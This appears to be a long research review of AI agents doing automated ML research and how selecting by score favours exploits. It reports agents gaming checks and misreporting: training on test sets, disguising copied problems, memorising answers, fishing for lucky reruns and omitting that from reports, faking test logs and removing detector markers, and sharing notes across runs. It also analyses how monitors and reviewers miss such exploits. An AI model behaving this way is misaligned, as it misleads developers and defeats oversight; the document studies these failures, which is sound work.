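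Some agents trained models directly on the test questions. Others wrote supposedly new training examples that closely copied those questions. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied problems, which made the copying harder to notice. Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model after its own training attempts failed, and noted this in a code comment.

Some violations were not clearly deliberate. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on evaluation data that the publisher had placed in a subset labelled "train". In another run, the same agent noted after about two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's API, then did so after about seven hours. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. Reminding agents of the rules during long runs might prevent such cases.

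Instructions affect how often agents cheat. When Prasad and colleagues removed four of the explicit rules from PostTrainBench, agents cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of four when the rules were in place. This comparison is rough because the runs also differed in length and in the model the agent was training. Li and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that agents rarely cheated when their instructions prohibited it. They collected so few natural examples for a benchmark on detecting exploits that they had to insert artificial ones.

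The effect may be smaller in BaitBench because the forbidden act is harder to recognize. Training on a test set is an obvious violation, but looking up a group's average resembles ordinary modelling, and an agent has to see that the warning about overlapping groups applies to its own method.

Rank and colleagues see a correlation between capability and rule-breaking, but their PostTrainBench results support it only weakly. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 23.2 percent, and the most flags for rule-breaking, 12 in 84 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came a close second with 21.6 percent and had no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 both broke the rules and scored only about 10 percent. Greater ability may help an agent find exploits, but it evidently does not determine whether the agent uses them.

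*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, warns against pooling exploit rates from different tests or using them to conclude that larger models cheat more. The tests differ in what an agent can see and in what counts as an exploit. Training methods may also affect the exploit rate. In one test the survey cites, the rate was 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for a version with further reinforcement learning.

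Prime Intellect's runs included Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are newer than the models in BaitBench and could be less likely to cheat. But the company had already closed the known loopholes, so the clean results may be due more to the set-up than to the models.

Even if better models and clearer rules make exploits rare, the outer loop can still select them. If 1 percent of runs use an exploit, a search of 100 independent runs has a 63 percent chance of including at least one that does, and that run may score far above the others. When Prasad and colleagues removed the rules from PostTrainBench, a two-hour run without an exploit scored 4.3 percent on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, while two with exploits scored 86.0 and 99.4 percent.

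The rate on a particular task can also be much higher than the average. Eight of the 12 flags for Claude Opus 4.6 were on HumanEval, where the agent had only 12 runs. If each flag came from a separate run, two thirds of those runs were contaminated, and a developer who kept the highest-scoring run would very likely have kept a contaminated one. PostTrainBench gives a flagged run the score of the untrained base model so that it won't be selected, but this works only if the auditor notices the exploit.

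## What people can still check about why a candidate won

An auditor who suspects a high-scoring run has to work out what produced the score. Developers need to know this even for runs that nobody suspects, because if they don't know why a recipe won, they can't tell whether it will win again on a larger model.

### Four tests of an explanation

A developer knows why a candidate won if the explanation passes four tests. First, the gain disappears when someone removes the change that supposedly caused it (an ablation). Second, the gain appears again when someone repeats the runs with new seeds. Third, someone uses the proposed mechanism to make a prediction that could have failed, and the prediction comes true. Fourth, the gain also appears on another model or dataset.

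Suppose an agent's edit to a five-minute training run improves the score by 0.003 bits per byte. The edit halves the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each weight update, and also changes how the model rescales the numbers passed between its layers. The gain remains when the developer restores the old rescaling, so the smaller batch size is responsible. Eight runs with new random seeds give much the same gain, so it was not luck. Smaller batches probably help by fitting more updates into five minutes. If so, the advantage should disappear when both versions make the same number of updates. If it does, the developer learns that the edit may be useless in a run that lasts for weeks, which the score alone could not have shown.

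An exploit can pass the first two tests, and becomes obvious only when someone asks how the change works.

A gain can also be real even when nobody has explained it. Karpathy, for example, tested 20 edits on a larger model only as a group. Removing each edit in turn would take 20 more runs of 1.8 hours each, or about 36 hours. Those runs would still miss the contribution of two edits that do the same job, because the model does nearly as well when only one of them is removed. Testing every combination of the 20 edits would take 2²⁰ runs, or more than a million.

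### What people learn by doing the work themselves

A researcher who runs experiments by hand gets some of this knowledge as a by-product. She usually has a reason for trying a change, so she starts the run with a possible mechanism in mind. Because she has to write and debug each change herself, she tends to make only a few at a time, which roughly isolates their effects. She also watches the loss and reads the model's output, and may notice that something looks wrong.

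Repeating a run and trying the change on another model both take extra compute, and people often skip them. The reason for making a change may be wrong even when the change helps.

Autoresearch has the agent form a hypothesis before each edit. But a developer who sees only the final recipe hasn't followed the reasoning behind it, and the agent's explanation should be tested as a person's would be.

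### Half an hour for a four-minute experiment

The agent in Karpathy's session tried about 700 modifications in two days, or one every four minutes. If a person spent half an hour on each, reading the edit and checking the comparison, the review would take 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. Keeping up over two eight-hour days would take 22 reviewers.

People therefore have to choose which edits to review. Reviewing only the 20 accepted edits would take 10 hours, but reviewers wouldn't see the failed attempts. A small gain is fairly convincing if it came from the agent's first attempt at an idea, and much less so if it was the best of 40 nearly identical attempts. Reviewers would also miss good edits that were rejected because another edit got a lucky score.

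Reading the agent's own summary of the whole search is faster still, taking perhaps half an hour, but the reader then depends on the agent to mention anything that would weaken its claims.

Reviewing a random sample of 35 runs would take 17.5 hours and give a rough idea of how often problems occur, but it would be a poor way to catch rare ones. If seven of the 700 runs contain an exploit, the sample has only about a 30 percent chance of including at least one of them. It has a 5 percent chance of including the winning run. Reviewing all the accepted edits and a sample of the rejected ones would cover more of these gaps and take about 27 hours.

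### One command in a million characters

A person can read an edit and its result in half an hour, but not everything the agent did. Li and colleagues built HackBench to test whether language models can read the full record. It contains 169 transcripts of agents working on 13 machine-learning research tasks, such as training a language model within a fixed compute budget. Every transcript contains at least one exploit. The median transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, and typically only one command is part of the exploit.

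At six characters per word and 240 words a minute, a person would need about 12 hours to read a median-length transcript and about 2,200 hours to read all 169. Much of the text is terminal output that a reader could skim, but the evidence may be there.

Only 41 of the transcripts contain a natural exploit, one that an agent used in a real run. To make the other 128, a language model inserted an exploit into an honest transcript and then altered the later output to match. Two other models audited the results, and people settled the cases where the two disagreed.

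The models under test had to identify the exact commands that made up each exploit. Precision is the percentage of flagged commands that really belonged to the exploit, and recall is the percentage of the exploit's commands that the model flagged. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Li and colleagues calculated all three for each transcript and then averaged them, so the formula does not hold exactly for the averages below.

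| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 50.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7 | 38.4 | 39.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

Even the best model on HackBench missed more than a quarter of the exploit commands. But finding the exact command is harder than noticing that a run looks suspicious, and a model that identifies roughly the right place could save a person hours of reading. HackBench doesn't measure the time saved because it tests only models working alone.

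It also can't show how often a model would raise a false alarm, since it includes no honest transcripts. False alarms could take up most of the reviewers' time. Suppose seven of 700 runs contain an exploit, and a model flags 70 percent of those and 10 percent of the honest runs. People would have to check about 74 runs, 69 of them honest. At half an hour each, this would take 37 hours, compared with 350 hours to check every run, and the model would still miss about two exploits.

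Real exploits could be harder to find than these results suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol screened the transcripts for natural exploits before people audited them, so the benchmark leaves out any that the model missed.

### When experts checked the results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to find a comparable method without internet access.

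Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and after adjusting for that, the part of the method that counted under the rules achieved only 15 percent. This gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

When Fable 5 and Sol stopped making progress, each reran nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Their transcripts show that they understood this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its report it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol left its reruns out of its report. A reviewer who read only the reports and looked at the best checkpoints would have missed most of this.

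Both reports also described the new methods in detail and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the reports left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both, though the reports were not directly untrue. They could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, people had to check every result.

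Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and their explanations were still unreliable. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial version of SDPO but didn't say so in its report. Claude Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, but its method contributed little to its score, which a simple ablation would have shown.

The task was demanding because it compared each agent's work with a successful human paper. The results cover one paper and a handful of agents. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

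In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts judge agents' research instead of measuring a score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, one about personas and one about TabPFN, a model for tabular data. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

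The authors rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found that the agents had chosen data and experiments without clear principles and drawn conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. The writing was so dense that it was hard to tell what mattered.

The agents had more difficulty testing explanations than proposing them. They suggested directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. When such a weak test found no effect, they reported that as a finding. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so they had the resources for better tests.

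The reviewers knew an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both points but consider the papers unambiguously poor. They also repeated one of the two experiments, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Experts found the problems in both studies, but the reviewers in the second study had already spent months on the same questions. A review this thorough also takes days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. It would take too long for most of the candidates in a large search.

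### How code review changed when output doubled

Software companies have already faced more AI-written work than people can easily review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged.

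The company met the goal after ten months. By then, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90 percent of them. It had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing code, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests.

| Pull requests that received | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
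| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month before and after the increase, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review, and handled the extra work by approving more without comment.

A written comment is only a rough sign of care, since a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to add. But AI-written code apparently doesn't need less discussion. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code.

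The share of the company's pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and its developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and reveal little about how easy the code will be to maintain.

This is less reassuring for the selection of training runs. Faulty software often crashes or draws customer complaints, and an engineer can then undo the change. A recipe that won by luck or through an exploit still produces a working model. That model may be slightly worse than one trained with another recipe, but no one will notice unless they train both.

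### What agents make easier to check

Agents also make it easier in some ways to find out why a candidate won. They can keep a record of every experiment, including those a person might discard and forget. Owen and Bye could identify the repeated runs because the transcripts included the agents' reasoning. A researcher who reran a model hoping for a lucky score probably wouldn't write down why.

Ablations also take much less of people's time when an agent runs them. Removing each of 20 edits in turn, with eight seeds for each version and eight more for the complete recipe, takes 168 runs. If each run takes five minutes, an agent could finish them on one GPU in 14 hours without anyone writing or launching anything. People tend to skip this work because it is tedious.

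The limited evidence suggests that agents don't reliably do such checks unprompted. Fewer than a third of the improvements that agents claimed in *Open-Endedness Bench* were real, and the agents in InnovationEval used their extra runs to try for a lucky result rather than to check whether a result was due to luck. But a developer can require ablations before accepting a result and have separate software run them.

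Agents may also find mistakes that people overlook. Li and colleagues had an agent build SilentTrain Bench, a set of ten tasks about bugs that make a model worse without producing an error message. Such bugs can distort a comparison between training runs for months. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, scored 64.2 out of 100 on the hardest version, where it had to repair the bug in a complete codebase and show that the repair worked. The task was easier than ordinary checking, however, because the model started with the information that each codebase contained a bug.

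Models can also review other agents' work. SilentTrain Bench came from a larger experiment in which an agent repeatedly revised a benchmark to make it harder. An agent can cheat at this by writing impossible tasks, so five model-based judges checked each version for problems such as leaked answers or missing information. In one run, the fifth version was the hardest so far. The model attempting it scored 47.4, and selection by score alone would have kept that version. But one judge found that its tasks were not feasible, so the agent went back to an earlier version and eventually produced one that all five judges passed, on which the model scored 43.5.

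All five judges used Muse Spark 1.1, the same model as the agent that wrote the benchmark. They could still catch the agent's mistakes because they had a different task and checked its claims against the files, but they may miss the same kinds of mistakes it does.

The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and they never recommended acceptance across dozens of revisions. The research agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments.

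### When human judgment is the only check

The checks described so far are most reliable when a claim can be tested by measurement. If a recipe is supposed to lower the loss, anyone with the code and enough compute can check by training with it again. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping the measurements outside the agent's control and recalculating them on data chosen to expose likely exploits. Both precautions matter when an agent might cheat. When the researchers allowed models to cheat on tasks where the models' best honest solutions had missed the target, 505 of 677 attempts reached it through a confirmed exploit.

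Some research produces no number that anyone can recalculate. People must rely partly on judgment to decide whether a benchmark measures research ability or whether an experiment supports its conclusion. If people are the only check, no later test will catch an error they miss. Agents also cheat more often in open-ended tasks, so accurate human judgment may matter most in these cases.

Reviewers' approval becomes less reliable as agents produce more candidates. Suppose agents produce 100 results, of which 10 are sound, and reviewers accept all the sound ones and reject 80 percent of the flawed ones. They accept 28 results, 18 of them flawed. If the agents produce 1,000 results but still only 10 are sound, the reviewers accept 208, 198 of them flawed. The flawed share of accepted results rises from 64 to 95 percent, even though the reviewers are just as careful. In effect, the search now selects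 for reviewers' approval, which favors errors they tend to miss.

Ordinary peer reviewers are probably less reliable than the reviewers in this example. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested this in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer could submit many agent-written papers and report only those that were accepted.

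This danger is limited for now because people review slowly. A search can use their judgments only a few times, so outer-loop pressure on human judgment remains weak. That pressure would become much stronger if developers trained or prompted a model to imitate the reviewers and let agents consult it thousands of times. The available models have clear biases in this role. When Li and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to compare sections of academic papers, the models preferred the AI-written version to the expert's original in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The comparisons tested writing quality, not correctness, but a search guided by such a judge would favor text that sounds like a model wrote it.

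People may be able to contribute more by defining the task than by inspecting the results. In the benchmark-building experiment, a one-sentence instruction from a person made little difference to one of the benchmarks, on which Muse Spark scored 84.4. With a detailed specification and source material chosen by a person, the agent produced a valid version on which the same model scored only 43.5. The experiment ran each condition only once and measured how difficult the benchmark became, so it does not show that better instructions would prevent exploits. But writing a specification takes the same effort whether the agent runs ten experiments or 700, while reviewing them takes more effort with every run.

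## Whether automated selection ends in edge solutions

Reviewers can read only a small share of what a large search produces, so the score decides most of what a developer keeps. Arbital's argument about edge instantiation suggests that this will go badly, because the highest-scoring solution tends to be a strange one. Applied to research agents, the argument needs four premises:

1. Some of the candidates that a search can reach are off target, meaning that they score well without serving the intended goal.
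2. Agents reach more of these off-target candidates than people do.
3. Off-target candidates outscore ordinary ones.
4. Nothing removes them before the developer uses the winner.

If all four premises are true, larger searches will increasingly end with winners that nobody intended, but the argument fails if any one of them is false.

### Memorized verses

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran the autoresearch loop on a task from their product, a bot that helps people memorize the Quran. The agents had to write a program that reads a speech-recognition transcript, decides which verses the person recited and splits the text by verse. The program also had to reject recordings that weren't recitations, which were four of the 258 real recordings in the data.

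The score was the sum of three errors:

score = detection error + splitting error + rejection error

Lower scores are better, and a program that rejects everything scores 2.0. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three runs with the same starting file and instructions. Each run had a limit of 30 experiments or one hour.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Experiments per run | 12–13 | 16–30 |
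| Verse numbers written into the program | 0 | 19–41 |
| Lines of code | 202–341 | 387–486 |

All six runs arrived at the same general method, which standardizes the spelling, uses short word sequences to find the likely chapter and then aligns the transcript with the text. After 13 experiments, Codex was only moderately ahead, with scores of 0.026 to 0.044 against Claude's final 0.062 to 0.088. It gained the rest of its lead later, largely by adding special cases, such as a garbled transcript that one program paired with the verse it came from. Claude refused to add such cases and described its remaining errors as unwinnable.

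Memorizing was easy because the agents worked on the same recordings that determined their score, and a report showed the correct verses after each miss. The instructions didn't forbid memorizing. Askarbekuly and colleagues had left this loophole by accident.

The count of verse numbers may include a few legitimate ones, such as chapter boundaries. Still, among the three Codex programs, those with more verse numbers scored better, and the one with 41 had the best score of all, 0.005. A developer who kept the program with the lowest score would have kept the one with the most hardcoded verses. Two of the Codex programs scored better than the correct answers, which got about 0.008 because two recordings had inconsistent labels. At that level, a lower score is almost no evidence that a program recognizes verses better.

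### The same agents without the answers

For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues changed four things. They set aside 107 recordings as a held-out set and left 151 for the search. The failure report no longer printed the correct verses. They told both agents that there was a held-out set and that memorized answers would not help on it. Each run took place in a fresh copy of the project, with no access to other runs.

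The last change came after Codex and Claude used channels that nobody had intended them to use. One Codex run read another run's logs and Claude's unfinished solution through the shared version history. Although Claude refused to memorize answers, it twice saved notes for "future runs" in its own long-term memory. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs of the second study and repeated them.

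With all four changes in place, neither agent's programs contained any hardcoded verse numbers. The design cannot show which change was responsible. Removing the correct verses from the failure report might have been enough, since Codex had been copying them, but so might telling the agents that memorization wouldn't help. Testing every combination of the four changes, with three runs per agent, would take 96 runs. Askarbekuly and colleagues think the most valuable next step is an experiment that varies only what the agents know about the held-out set.

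They had expected Codex's solutions to transfer poorly. On the held-out recitations, however, Codex's combined error in detecting and splitting verses averaged 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude, and varied much less between runs. Codex did worse on the full score, 0.251 against 0.121, because one of its programs accepted one of the two held-out recordings that weren't recitations, which added 0.5 to that program's score. Between the search data and the held-out data, scores worsened by an average of 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude, but without that mistake Codex's would have worsened by only about 0.064.

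Codex therefore produced both the programs with the most memorized answers and the general method that transferred best. One likely reason is that it usually kept working after Claude had stopped. In the first study, the easiest way to improve a working program was to copy an answer from the failure report. In the second, Codex had to improve the method itself, and Askarbekuly and colleagues found that its extra tuning did not hurt performance on held-out data.

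Persistence can't be the whole explanation. One Codex run stopped after eight experiments, about as early as the Claude runs did, yet its error of 0.088 was lower than that of two of the three Claude runs. Codex may have written better alignment code. Three runs per agent on one task are too few to tell, or to establish a lasting difference between the two products.

The best program now runs in the bot, where it replaced a pipeline that people had built by hand over several months. The new program's held-out score was 0.079, against 0.760 for the old pipeline (lower is better). On the recitations themselves, its error is about a third of the old pipeline's. The gap in total scores is about tenfold because one wrongly accepted recording added 0.5 to the old pipeline's score. The old pipeline's developers also never tuned it for this score.

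### Whether agents reach more off-target candidates than people

The first premise is hard to deny, since any score based on a limited set of examples will differ from the goal somewhere. The second is less certain. No people took part in the recitation experiments, so the results can't show whether a programmer would have memorized fewer answers. She could have memorized them too, but she would probably have known that they were useless to the bot's users.

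Most agents seem to stay close to methods that people already use. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents ran 1,197 experiments on three training tasks with no human choices during the search. The agents improved all three starting recipes, mainly by combining and adapting known techniques. Only 13.1 percent of the experiments were classified as architecture, although this undercounts structural changes because agents working on other parts of the recipe sometimes made them too. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of a single run, describes an agent that kept building on its current best version and avoided risks after failures.

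Searches may become even more conventional as they run longer. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed autoresearch loops for hundreds of edits on four language-model tasks. The agents kept changing different lines of code, but the number of distinct ideas behind the changes fell by 50 to 70 percent. In the pre-training task, 74 percent of the edits accepted by round 200 adjusted the learning-rate schedule or the settings of AdamW, a standard optimizer. A typical edit raised the warm-up from 200 to 220 steps.

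He and colleagues suggest that this narrowing reinforces itself. Language models tend to propose common edits, and small adjustments are more likely than structural changes to produce a reliable gain. The accepted edits then become part of the history the agent works from, so it proposes more like them.

An agent can still make a very large change of a familiar kind. In one of Ning and colleagues' tasks, agents had to improve a small model's score on CORE, a collection of language benchmarks, within a fixed training time. The agents found a faster way to compute attention and used the time saved to train on more data. They raised the target ratio of data to model size from 12 to 100 and then to 130, and the final recipe improved the CORE score by 38.7 percent.

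This may simply be a better recipe. But very long pre-training can make a model harder to fine-tune, and Ning and colleagues judged the recipe by its CORE score, which does not measure that. For a developer who wanted a base for fine-tuning, the winning recipe could be an edge solution even though all its parts are ordinary. This is an inference from the earlier fine-tuning studies.

Another winning solution is hard to label as either a real improvement or an edge solution. In a task to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, agents saved some of the time by skipping validation checks whose results were only logged. The program finished sooner and its accuracy still met the required level, but this change did not make learning more efficient.

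### Whether off-target candidates score higher

He and colleagues also measured how much of the agents' progress carried over to audit data, which tested similar abilities on different material. For the pre-training task, for example, the search used validation loss on one text collection, and the audit used two others. They compared autoresearch with a random search that drew from edits the same language model had proposed at the start.

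The table gives the gains after 300 rounds. The audit gains are approximate because each is the average gain in score multiplied by the average fraction that carried over.

| Task | Autoresearch: gain in score | Autoresearch: audit gain | Random search: gain in score | Random search: audit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (reduction in loss) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.057 |
| Instruction tuning (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
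| Mathematical reasoning (points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Prompt writing (points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Autoresearch gained about twice as much as random search on the score, but only slightly more on the audit. It kept 38 to 49 percent of its gains, while random search kept 74 to 81 percent. Some loss is unavoidable when the second test is different, since points on two benchmarks aren't exactly equivalent. But both methods were audited on the same tests, so much of autoresearch's additional score seems to have come from edits that suited the particular test used for scoring.

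This supports only a mild form of the third premise. The agents' final recipes still did better on the audit than their starting recipes, and no worse than those found by random search. The experiments also used one GPU and three to five runs per task.

Evolutionary code search is a more extreme case. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own program while the language model inside it stays fixed. The system keeps an archive of versions and tends to pick high scorers as parents for new ones. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80 rounds raised the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20 to 50 percent.

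Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that its agent repeatedly invented the results of tools it hadn't used. It sometimes wrote a fake log of passing tests and later treated the log as real. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. They put special markers around the records of real tool calls, so that a program could detect a fake record when the model wrote those markers itself. An agent that always used its tools and never faked a tool call would score 2.0.

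Over 150 rounds, the best version that followed the instructions scored 1.67. Another version scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers the detector looked for, which the instructions had forbidden. A comment in the code described the replacement as a "structured format", so a hurried reviewer might have taken the edit for routine tidying.

The third premise predicts this result, because the off-target version was quicker to find than the best legitimate one and scored higher. But this is one example, the detector was easy to disable, and the system was rewriting an agent's code rather than a training recipe.

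*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a less dramatic case, in which AlphaEvolve designed probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The search ended with a program that had complicated gating and regularization. In the final tests, AlphaEvolve's programs improved on the starting probe by less than progress during the search had suggested. The paper also reports unintentional reward hacking.

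### Whether anything removes the off-target winners

An exploit can do more damage in an evolutionary search than in a simple sweep, because a version with an inflated score may become the parent of many others. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit could spread through the whole population this way. Its system, Vesper, has a separate agent read every program that passes the evaluation. Flagged programs cannot become parents, but exploits that the agent misses can still spread.

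The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine's records to trace the missing markers to one edit. Hiding the detector's code from the agent had made such tricks less common, but the version with the perfect score appeared even with the code hidden.

He and colleagues tested an automatic safeguard. Every ten rounds, their system compares the gain in score with the gain on the audit data. If the difference is too large, it restores an earlier version and tells the agent that the recent edits failed, without revealing the audit result. On average, this raised the share of the gain that carried over from 44 to 67 percent. Adding two measures that steer the agent away from repeated ideas raised the share to 79 percent, and the gain in score was only 2 percent smaller than with ordinary autoresearch.

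He and colleagues also tested the final versions on data that no part of the system had used, because an audit that influences the search becomes part of the selection. On this data, 74 percent of the gain carried over, compared with 41 percent for ordinary autoresearch.

The fourth premise is therefore false for faults that a second measure can detect, if somebody uses that measure. It is more plausible when the developer has no measure of what the score leaves out. For example, a team that never fine-tunes its candidates during the search has no result that would make it reject a recipe that is bad for fine-tuning.

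### Short recipes and gains that transfer

One objection is that winning recipes are usually short, which leaves little room for memorized answers. Codex's 41 verse numbers would not have fit into the 32-token prompts of Bertran and colleagues.

A short recipe can still exploit a flaw in the score. Suppose a language model judges a chatbot's answers and prefers long ones. "Train on longer answers" is a very short recipe, and it would raise the score just as well on new questions marked by the same judge. This example is hypothetical, but the agents in the weak-to-strong study did find an equally short shortcut, which was to choose the most common answer to a mathematics problem.

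Another objection is that many gains transfer. Karpathy's 20 changes also helped a larger model. The Darwin Gödel Machine developed an agent with one language model, and the agent also improved on the original when it ran on others. The success rate rose from 19.0 to 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0 to 33.0 percent with o3-mini. A version developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of the problems in Polyglot, another coding benchmark, compared with 14.2 percent for the original agent. Luck or a peculiarity of one model is unlikely to explain these results.

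How strongly a transferred gain indicates progress toward the goal depends on how the two tests differ. If developers try a recipe on a larger model but keep the same scoring method, any fault in that method will affect both tests. Moving to another benchmark is a stronger test. But SWE-bench and Polyglot both reward code that passes tests, so neither would detect that an agent's code was hard for people to maintain. This objection also concerns what the tests can detect, and it doesn't show that the transferred gains were off target.

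Agents also tend to stay near human recipes, which is reassuring because people have experience with the side effects of familiar methods. This limits how strange a winner can be, but does less to ensure that the winner is right. Familiar settings can also be off target, as the default weight decay was in the OLMo-2 experiments.

### How extreme a recipe can be

Most training settings can't move to an extreme without affecting the score, unlike the size of Hibbard's smiling faces. If the learning rate is too high, for example, training breaks down and the score gets worse. An honestly scored model also has to predict real text well to get a low validation loss. A search over such settings will probably go only mildly off target, as when an agent spends its last hundred rounds adjusting the warm-up.

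An agent that writes whole programs has more freedom. The extreme solution to the recitation task would have been a table of all 258 recordings and their answers. The failure reports would have helped an agent build one, but even Codex kept a working general method and memorized answers only for some of the recordings it got wrong.

An ordinary recipe can also produce an extreme model. A recipe might specify reinforcement learning on a judge's score and leave only the length of training to the outer loop. Choosing the longest run would look unremarkable, but it would give gradient descent more steps to adjust billions of weights toward whatever the judge scores highly. If this reasoning is right, checking recipes for anything strange will miss the most important cases, and developers need to examine the models themselves.

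Present results may also be a poor guide to how more capable agents will behave. A system can seem to produce only normal solutions until it gains access to a wider range of options, which Arbital calls the context change problem. This makes the prediction hard to refute with today's evidence, so it helps to specify which observations would count for or against it.

| Observation | If winners are only mildly off target | If winners are edge solutions | Evidence so far |
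|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on the goal as the search continues | rises more slowly than the score, or levels off | falls below what a shorter search had achieved | audit gains lagged behind the score but stayed positive after 300 rounds |
| The next winner after developers fix a fault | is an ordinary solution | exploits another fault | ordinary in the recitation study, new exploits in the weak-to-strong study |
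| Settings that the score ignores or barely limits | stay near their usual values | move steadily towards a limit | mostly usual values, with the data ratio of 130 as a possible exception |
| The top scorer compared with other high scorers | serves the goal at least as well on average | serves the goal worse | none of these studies made this comparison |

The comparison in the last row would take fairly little work. After a search over 700 candidates, a developer could take the top scorer and ten others drawn at random from the 35 highest-scoring, then measure all 11 on the intended goal, for example by fine-tuning each model and testing it with customers. If the score's errors are mostly noise, the top scorer should still be the best choice on average, although its lead will shrink. If the top scorer does worse than the ten random candidates in search after search, the developer would get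 better models by choosing at random from the top 35 than by keeping the top scorer.

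## Selecting models on safety scores

To compare the top-scoring model with ten others, a developer needs a second measure of the behavior it wants. For a customer-support assistant, customers eventually provide one. But deception or sabotage may be rare, hard to see or too harmful to wait for, so safety tests are often a developer's main reason for trusting a model before release.

Developers use safety scores both to choose between candidate models and as evidence that the chosen model is safe. Choosing a model by its scores makes those scores weaker evidence, because if a team keeps changing a model until it passes a test, the final model will pass whether or not it is safe.

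### Retrying and editing

Suppose half of the models a developer could train are misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what the developer intends. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. The developer trains a model, discards it if it fails, and starts again with a recipe chosen without regard to the test. Of every 100 models, 45 aligned and 5 misaligned ones pass, so 10 percent of the passing models are misaligned. If the attempts are independent, that figure is the same whether the first model passes or the first 49 fail and the 50th passes.

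Now suppose an agent reads each test result and edits the recipe in response. Some edits may change only the behavior the test measures. If the edits raise the pass rate of misaligned models to 60 percent and change nothing else, 30 misaligned models pass alongside the 45 aligned ones, and the misaligned share of passing models rises to 40 percent. The agent might need only two or three edits to do this. The damage comes from using test results to guide the edits, so counting attempts won't reveal it.

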